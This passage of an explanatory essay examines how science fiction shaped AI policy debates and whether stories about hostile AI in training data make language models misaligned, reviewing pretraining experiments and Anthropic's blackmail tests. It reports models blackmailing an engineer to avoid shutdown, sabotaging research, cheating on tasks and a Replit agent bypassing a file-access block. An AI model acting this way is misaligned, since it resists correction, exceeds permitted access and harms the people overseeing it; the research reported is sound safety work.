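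Carpenter (2016), in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, studied science fiction's role in the campaign by interviewing leading advocates and attending its main events. The campaigners used films when it suited them. In 2014 their coordinator, Mary Wareham, published a piece called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". Their opponents accused them of frightening the public with Hollywood images.

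The political scientist Charli Carpenter had tested that accusation in a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, whose questions mentioned either "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons" at random. The wording made no significant difference to how many people opposed the weapons. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it", though she thought the name did affect media coverage. If so, the name could have helped put the subject on the agenda even without changing anyone's opinion of the weapons.

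### Young and Carpenter's experiment

Changing two words is a fairly weak test of how decades of films have affected opinion. Kevin Young and Carpenter went further in "Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?", a 2018 article in *International Studies Quarterly*. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and franchises they had seen from a list of popular ones, several of which featured killer robots. Half answered this before giving their opinions on autonomous weapons, and half answered it afterwards. If being reminded of killer robots makes people more hostile to such weapons, the first half should have been more opposed.

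Overall, they were not. The "killer robots" label again had no significant effect. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and answering the film questions first strengthened this opposition only among the heaviest viewers. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They gave philosophical, moral and tactical reasons for not leaving decisions about killing to machines.

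Nobody assigned people to watch science fiction, so heavy viewers may oppose these weapons for some other reason, such as their politics or an interest in technology. The effect of the reminder is better evidence because the order of the questions was random, but that effect appeared only in a subgroup.

The finding of no effect on everyone else also has limits. With 500 people in each half and a simple choice between support and opposition, the experiment would detect a true difference of six percentage points only about half the time. More importantly, both halves had grown up in a country where nearly everyone knows *The Terminator*, so the experiment could measure only the effect of reminding people of such films just before they answered, not what they would think if no such films existed.

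The AI researcher Timnit Gebru told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that pop culture has "huge power to shape peoples' thinking". That may be true, but Bode et al. (2024) write in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that we know relatively little about whether stories about AI influence what different publics think, and that most surveys on autonomous weapons cover a single country. The influence of *The Terminator* also can't easily explain why opinions change with the circumstances. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, which reports a newer experiment in several countries, notes that support in American experiments depends on the context, although many of those experiments used terrorists as the targets, which may have raised approval. If people opposed these weapons mainly because they feared that robots would rebel, the choice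 of target should matter less.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Forty years after Reagan's question, President Joe Biden also watched a film about a dangerous computer at Camp David. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched it with Biden and said that if the president had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Boak and O'Brien reported the remark for the Associated Press in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (2023), on the day Biden signed a long executive order on AI.

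Reed was in the room, so there is no reason to doubt that Biden saw the film and found it worrying. But the same report shows that Biden had other reasons for concern. His cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how software could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. In June, before the film opened in July, he told a group of civil society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed.

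Most of the order fits these other influences better than it fits the film. It told the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content, which Boak and O'Brien link to Biden's worry about false images and scams. It also covered privacy, civil rights and workers. The part closest to the Entity required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. The order's definition of the most powerful models included the abilities to help make biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and evade human control through deception. Researchers had been discussing all three for years, so the film isn't needed to explain why they were included. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

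No case from 2025 or 2026 is as well documented. The closest may be that of Vice President JD Vance, who told columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario with an ending in which AI systems kill nearly everyone. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Reading the scenario evidently did not persuade him that a pause would work, and nobody has traced a decision to his reading of it.

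### Looking for an enemy

In most of these cases the film gave people an easy way to raise a subject they might otherwise have avoided. A president can ask a general about a plot he saw at the weekend without understanding computer networks. "Terminator conundrum" is also much easier to remember than "appropriate levels of human judgment". This helps when experts know about a risk but can't get anyone senior to listen.

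Officials who have learned about a danger from a film may look for the film's version of it. Eshelman and Derrick (2015), in *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, an article for an American military journal, warn that giving machines human motives is good for the box office but potentially hazardous for policy. They list computer worms such as ILOVEYOU and Code Red, which seriously damaged businesses and governments without hostile intent or a political agenda. The people who wrote the worms may have meant harm, but the programs only followed instructions.

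Eshelman and Derrick thought that the US military had made something like this mistake. Its Cyber Command was supposed to defend military networks against any threat, but seemed to focus on human hackers working for governments or terrorist groups. A defender who looks only for human enemies could miss a system that causes harm while carrying out an ordinary task. Eshelman and Derrick imagined one that saves energy by shutting down a power grid that people depend on but the system has little use for.

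During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had very little time to check, and they fired, killing both airmen. Asking how often the system misidentified aircraft might have helped prevent the accident, but asking whether it might rebel against its makers would not have.

The film image of rebelling machines can mislead both sides in a debate over autonomous weapons if they argue about whether the weapons will revolt instead of how often the weapons will make mistakes. Despite the silliness of the films, Eshelman and Derrick asked the Defense Department to set up a working group on advanced AI and to study how machines could follow ethical rules.

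### Whether the talk serves AI companies

Some critics think that fear of a machine takeover misleads policy in ways that suit AI companies. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema magazine, O'Sullivan points out that the people warning most loudly about superintelligence are often the ones building it. He argues that the warnings make their companies look like reluctant guardians of humanity, which helps them raise enormous sums and makes questions about how they treat workers or the environment seem petty. People who believe the technology is both inevitable and deadly may conclude that only its makers can be trusted to manage it.

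O'Sullivan argues that AI already does harm without being superintelligent. Handheld devices direct the movements of Amazon warehouse workers and monitor their bathroom breaks. Badly paid workers, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them out. He complains that Biden's order mentioned labour and discrimination but reserved its strongest obligations for very large models, and that Britain set up a taskforce focused on extreme risks.

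Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why such talk might suit investors in particular. Promises and threats set in a vague, distant future are nearly impossible to check, so they can keep attracting money for much longer than ordinary hype. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, adds that institutes sympathetic to the industry help spread these speculations, and that eager journalists then exaggerate them.

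Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic research on existential risk from AI. They searched two large databases of scholarly journals in September 2024 and found 233 items. After removing duplicates and papers that did not fit, they had 81 peer-reviewed papers, each read by at least two of the three reviewers. Many papers defined AI by comparing it with humans, and a considerable proportion relied on speculative qualities such as consciousness. Estimates of dates and probabilities were very common. Almost none discussed the chips, investment and political support that an uncontrollable AI would need.

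They conclude that these futures are mostly "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. They also argue that companies promote the idea of AGI to increase their value, and that attention given to one future is not available for other problems.

The review is useful evidence of weak arguments in the academic literature. A paper that gives a precise probability of doom without explaining where the computers will come from deserves the criticism. But Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, and their sample excluded them, so weak journal articles don't show that the best arguments are weak. The review also didn't investigate companies' motives. Only one of the 81 papers explicitly addressed the strategic interests of large technology companies, so the charge against the companies comes mostly from the reviewers'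 own reading of politics.

One doubtful part of that reading is the claim that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress, and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

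People who take the risk seriously can also cite California's bill SB 1047 against the claim that companies encouraged talk of extinction to avoid regulation, because such talk nearly led to regulation. The bill would have required safety testing of the most powerful models and made developers liable for some catastrophes. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, helped to draft it. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to the bill, although Anthropic came round to it after amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

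This does not completely clear the companies. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI, and large companies can afford licences more easily than their smaller rivals. The record fits the idea that companies like warnings that make their products sound important and dislike rules that could cost them money. That motive is a reason to give their word less weight, but, as with fears that come from films, it doesn't make a warning false. Many of the people who issue the warnings have no such interest. Butler was a sheep farmer, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the companies from building superintelligence at all.

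The complaint about present harms is harder to answer, because Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction tested readers, not governments. Britain's taskforce is probably O'Sullivan's best example, since its experts could have worked on something else. But he does not show that governments would have protected warehouse workers if nobody had mentioned extinction, and politicians neglected many workplace problems long before they had heard of superintelligence.

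Some policies would help with both present harms and the risk of losing control of AI. Outside inspectors could check whether software treats warehouse workers fairly and whether a powerful model resists being switched off, though each check would require different skills. O'Sullivan grants that abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions of control that later informed policy. He also suggests that developers could be required to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research, which many of the people he criticises have also been asking for.

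## What the story does to AI systems trained on it

Language models learn from much of the text that people have put online, including plot summaries of *The Terminator*, arguments about whether machines could wage war on humans, and research papers on how to prevent it. Some AI researchers worry that models pick up from such material how an AI is supposed to behave. If they do, writing about machines turning on us could make it slightly more likely to happen.

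### How a story could shape a model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text. To predict a story about a ship's computer well, it has to learn what such computers tend to do in fiction. A pretrained model can continue text in almost any voice, so developers use post-training to turn it into an assistant with one fairly steady character.

But post-training can't cover every situation, and in the ones it misses, the model may do whatever its pretraining text suggests an AI would do. Suppose a company trains an assistant on thousands of polite conversations, then puts it in charge of an email account, where it reads that a newer model will replace it on Friday. The polite conversations contain nothing like this, so the assistant may act like the AIs in the many films that do.

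Self-fulfilling misalignment is the worry that a model may become misaligned partly because its training text describes AI systems as misaligned. The name comes from Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who set out the idea in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he says the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

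There was a little evidence that stories about AI misbehaving affect the models trained on them. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Researchers trained some versions of Claude on invented documents in which Claude constantly cheated to get credit for its tasks, and other versions on documents in which it never did. On a hard task that was easy to cheat on, the versions trained on stories of cheating cheated more. But further training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the difference. The researchers had also added the documents after pretraining, when new text has more influence than it would if mixed in with a huge number of web pages. One commenter on Turner's essay therefore wanted somebody to mix "doom text" into the pretraining data itself and check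 whether the effect stayed strong.

### Four models with different training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did roughly that. They compared language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Such models are small by current standards, but small enough that a research group can afford to train several from scratch. Each learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The models differed in what that text contained about AI:

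- One model got ordinary web text.
- One got the same text after a filter had taken out most documents about AI, as well as documents that mention other intelligent non-human beings in a negative way, such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged about 9 percent of the pretraining documents.
- One got ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which an AI takes a misaligned action. These made up about 1 percent of the total.
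- One got ordinary text plus a similar amount of synthetic text in which an AI faces the same kind of choice and behaves well.

Other AI models wrote the nearly 15 million synthetic documents as research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction passages and film plots.

Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In a question inspired by *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor, and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to check whether any effect carried over to new situations.

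The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after post-training.

| Training text | Matched questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Matched questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| AI documents filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

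The difference between models trained on ordinary text and those trained on filtered text is the most direct evidence for Turner's hypothesis, because it reflects what people have actually written about AI. Removing that writing cut misaligned choices by 14 points on the matched questions and 18 on the others. But the filter removed news reports and safety research as well as stories about killer robots, so this comparison can't show which of them caused the effect.

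Adding misaligned examples had surprisingly little effect. Each question had two options, so 51 percent is about how often a model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action. On the held-out questions, the extra examples made no difference. Perhaps ordinary web text already contains so much about dangerous AI that adding more has little effect.

The aligned examples had a far larger effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. They also worked much better than filtering. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of these documents the AI considers the bad option before rejecting it, whereas the model trained on filtered text had hardly seen an AI face such a choice. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by only two to four percentage points.

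### What was left after post-training

All four models then received the same post-training, and the one with added misaligned examples behaved better than the ordinary one, at 27 percent against 35. It also did better than the model trained on filtered text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained early on many examples of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. That is possible, but this model had begun to improve before post-training, while its training text still contained the misaligned documents, and they have no explanation for that.

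Some of this could be luck. A full training run takes about 20,000 hours of computing on expensive chips, so the researchers trained each model only once. Their margins of error account for differences in question wording, but not for variation between training runs on the same text.

The effect also depended on timing. In further experiments, Tice and colleagues left pretraining unchanged and added misaligned documents only in a short final stage before post-training, using about a tenth as many. Misaligned choices on the matched questions rose to 73.5 percent. After post-training they were still at 46 percent, 11 points above the ordinary model. So misaligned examples can do lasting harm, at least in small models, if they come late enough in training. Novels on the web are not especially likely to appear at that point, and developers, who choose what goes into the final stage, could easily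 keep such text out.

Most of the benefit of the aligned examples survived post-training, though misaligned choices rose from 9 to 13 percent. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to their post-training data, which dealt mainly with people misusing the model, for example by asking for dangerous information, rather than with deception or power-seeking by the model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which tests another way to build good values into pretraining, found almost the reverse. Its models scored about the same as ordinary ones throughout pretraining, and most of the difference appeared only after post-training. The two papers used different texts and methods, so they don't contradict each other, but nobody yet has a good account of how pretraining and post-training interact.

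A multiple-choice question is also a weak test of behaviour. A model of this size can't carry out a long plan, so the percentages measure only which action it picks from a list. A more capable model with better post-training might respond quite differently.

### Claude and the blackmail test

The other main evidence comes from much larger models in a more lifelike test. *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, put models from several developers into invented dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the wipe. Like HAL, the model faces being shut down, and its threat is opposition in Brooks's sense, though a long way from war.

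The researchers had deliberately left the models no harmless way to reach their goals. When an ethical way existed, the models preferred it, and Anthropic knew of no case of such harmful behavior in real use at the time. Still, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for the model's bad behaviour. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Training for other skills, such as coding, might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining.

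The researchers concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model could only talk, whereas in the test it could send emails. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, adds that when they ran a reduced form of the old post-training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. If post-training had been causing the problem, misbehaviour should have increased.

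In a scenario where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the instructions gave the AI another name than when they called it Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. They think that under another name it plays the kind of AI described in its pretraining data, while the name Claude keeps it closer to the character it learned in post-training. Sabotage was still fairly common under the name Claude, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

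If pretraining had given the model bad expectations about AI, different stories might improve them. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write fiction about a superintelligent AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. None of the stories was about blackmail or anything similar. The researchers trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on some general conversations. This model misbehaved significantly less than one trained on the conversations alone.

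A larger collection, which combined documents about the constitution with stories about well-behaved AI, worked better and cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The researchers can't say how much of this came from the stories. In related experiments, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories portrayed an AI that handles ordinary difficult conversations calmly and sets healthy boundaries. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this psychological health matters, but they accept that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

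Kutasov and colleagues also found a more efficient remedy than stories. They trained Claude on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. That cut misbehaviour, averaged over blackmail and two other tests, from 22 percent to about 3. Training on about ten times as much text in which an AI simply declined to misbehave, in situations much like the tests, cut it only to 15 percent. Examples that explain why an action is wrong seem to have helped more than examples of avoiding it.

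Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The result is less impressive for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because they were trained on scenarios built to resemble the test. In less familiar situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

### Whether science fiction was to blame

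Newspapers and websites reported all this as a discovery about science fiction. Leistner reported in Euronews that Anthropic thought fictional stories online had caused the blackmail attempts (*Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*). Ars Technica's headline was similar, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), though the article itself was more careful. The Next Web (2026) went further, writing that Claude "did what the stories said it would do".

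Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a post on X in which Anthropic said it believed the original source of the threats was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Such text includes safety papers and forum arguments as well as fiction. In the technical version, Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction, but they didn't test that.

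Their experiments give decent support to the claim that safety training had a gap and that the model's behavior in that gap came from pretraining. They don't show which part of the pretraining text was responsible. Good stories reduced the blackmail, but they could have done so whatever caused it. To show that science fiction was the cause, somebody would have to remove it from the pretraining text, keep everything else, and run the blackmail test again. Nobody appears to have done this with a model capable of taking the test.

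The name experiment has the same limitation. It suggests that the model behaves worse when it moves away from the Claude character, but not that it moves towards HAL. IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* describes the experiment as a test of blackmail, but the published result is about sabotaging research.

The behaviour could have come from other sources. In one run, the model wrote that being shut down would end its ability to serve its goal, so it had to prevent that. This is Barrat's argument for why a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off, and a capable model might work it out from the goal in its instructions without copying any villain. The model could also have learned blackmail from accounts of humans, since thrillers and court reports are full of people who threaten to reveal an affair.

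Stories about people might affect AI systems as much as stories about robots do. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers gave existing models extra training on short stories with only human characters. In one, they trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which featured a helpful adviser who starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The resulting assistant did the same in 16 percent of conversations with a user who insulted it, but never did so when the user was polite.

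In another experiment, helpful characters in the stories started talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about half of its conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about a tenth. The researchers swapped the bees and crows in some runs, so the difference wasn't because bees are easier to talk about. In preliminary tests, AI characters didn't influence the assistant significantly more than human ones did.

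If this holds for pretraining too, Skynet may be a fairly weak influence, since it has almost nothing in common with a polite assistant. HAL is closer, because it is courteous and well informed until the crew plan to disconnect it, but so are some human characters, such as the butler in a murder mystery. The paper also cites a 2023 study that looked for the training text behind an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in the desert. Even if all text about robots were removed from the training data, plenty of material about wanting to stay alive would remain.

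But these stories made up most or all of the extra training, while real pretraining mixes each story with an enormous amount of other text. When the researchers diluted the stories with other text, the models kept some simple habits, but the effect was much weaker in an experiment meant to look more like pretraining.

Tice and colleagues also tried using fiction alone, adding stories about good AI characters in the last stage before post-training. These included classics such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the synthetic documents about high-stakes choices, perhaps because much of a story is scenery and plot, with little bearing on choices such as whether to deceive one's developers. Kutasov and colleagues got better results from fiction with larger models, so model size or the quality of the stories might matter.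 Both groups tested benevolent fiction as a remedy, and nobody has separated the harm done by uprising stories from the effect of other writing about AI.

Neither team tested whether a model would take part in a war, and no result here suggests that stories would make many systems act together against people.

The Next Web's writer took some comfort from the idea that Claude was only repeating a pattern and had no goals of its own. Kyle would get the same email either way, but the distinction matters for fixing the problem, since training on different text could perhaps remove a pattern learned from text.

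### Whether people should write differently

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has had to answer the complaint that if stories about hostile machines help to produce hostile machines, perhaps people should stop writing them. It replied that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does, and offered Claude 4 as evidence, since it mostly behaves like a helpful assistant rather than the Terminator. But Anthropic now attributes blackmail by Claude 4 models to pretraining. The reply is right about ordinary conversations, which post-training covers well, but the hypothesis is about situations that post-training doesn't cover.

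The group argues more convincingly that some misbehaviour has nothing to do with stories. Its example is an AI agent at the software company Replit that was told not to edit an important file. When the company blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the change. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks could produce this behaviour even if nobody had written about robots. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't expect their stories to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

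The best argument for leaving writers alone is that one more novel would make no measurable difference. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of misaligned examples in pretraining, roughly the length of 38,000 novels. Misalignment rose six points on the matched questions and didn't change on the others, and the model was better behaved after post-training. A famous story has more influence than its length suggests, because thousands of people summarise it and argue about it, but *The Terminator* has already had that effect and it can't be undone.

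Developers are in a much better position to act. They can filter out the worst material or add many examples of AI behaving well. Adding examples seems to work better, and models can write them, so novelists don't have to stop writing about villainous AI. The AI Futures Project pointed out that if bad examples can make a model worse, good ones can also improve it.

Asking safety researchers to keep quiet would make it harder for them to warn anyone or check one another's work, and the benefit would probably be tiny. Some people may also like the hypothesis for the wrong reasons. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* predicted that critics would use the hypothesis as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" by claiming that the only real danger from AI is the people who worry about it. The evidence doesn't support that claim, since even the model trained on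 text with almost no discussion of AI chose the misaligned action in nearly a third of the matched questions.

The case for care is stronger with technical detail than with stories. Another story about a robot army adds little to what a model can do, but a precise account of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help it work out when it isn't being monitored. Tice and colleagues think filtering such material may still be worthwhile. Researchers who publish it can ask developers to leave it out of training, and website owners can try to block the programs that collect text, though no method of blocking them is foolproof.
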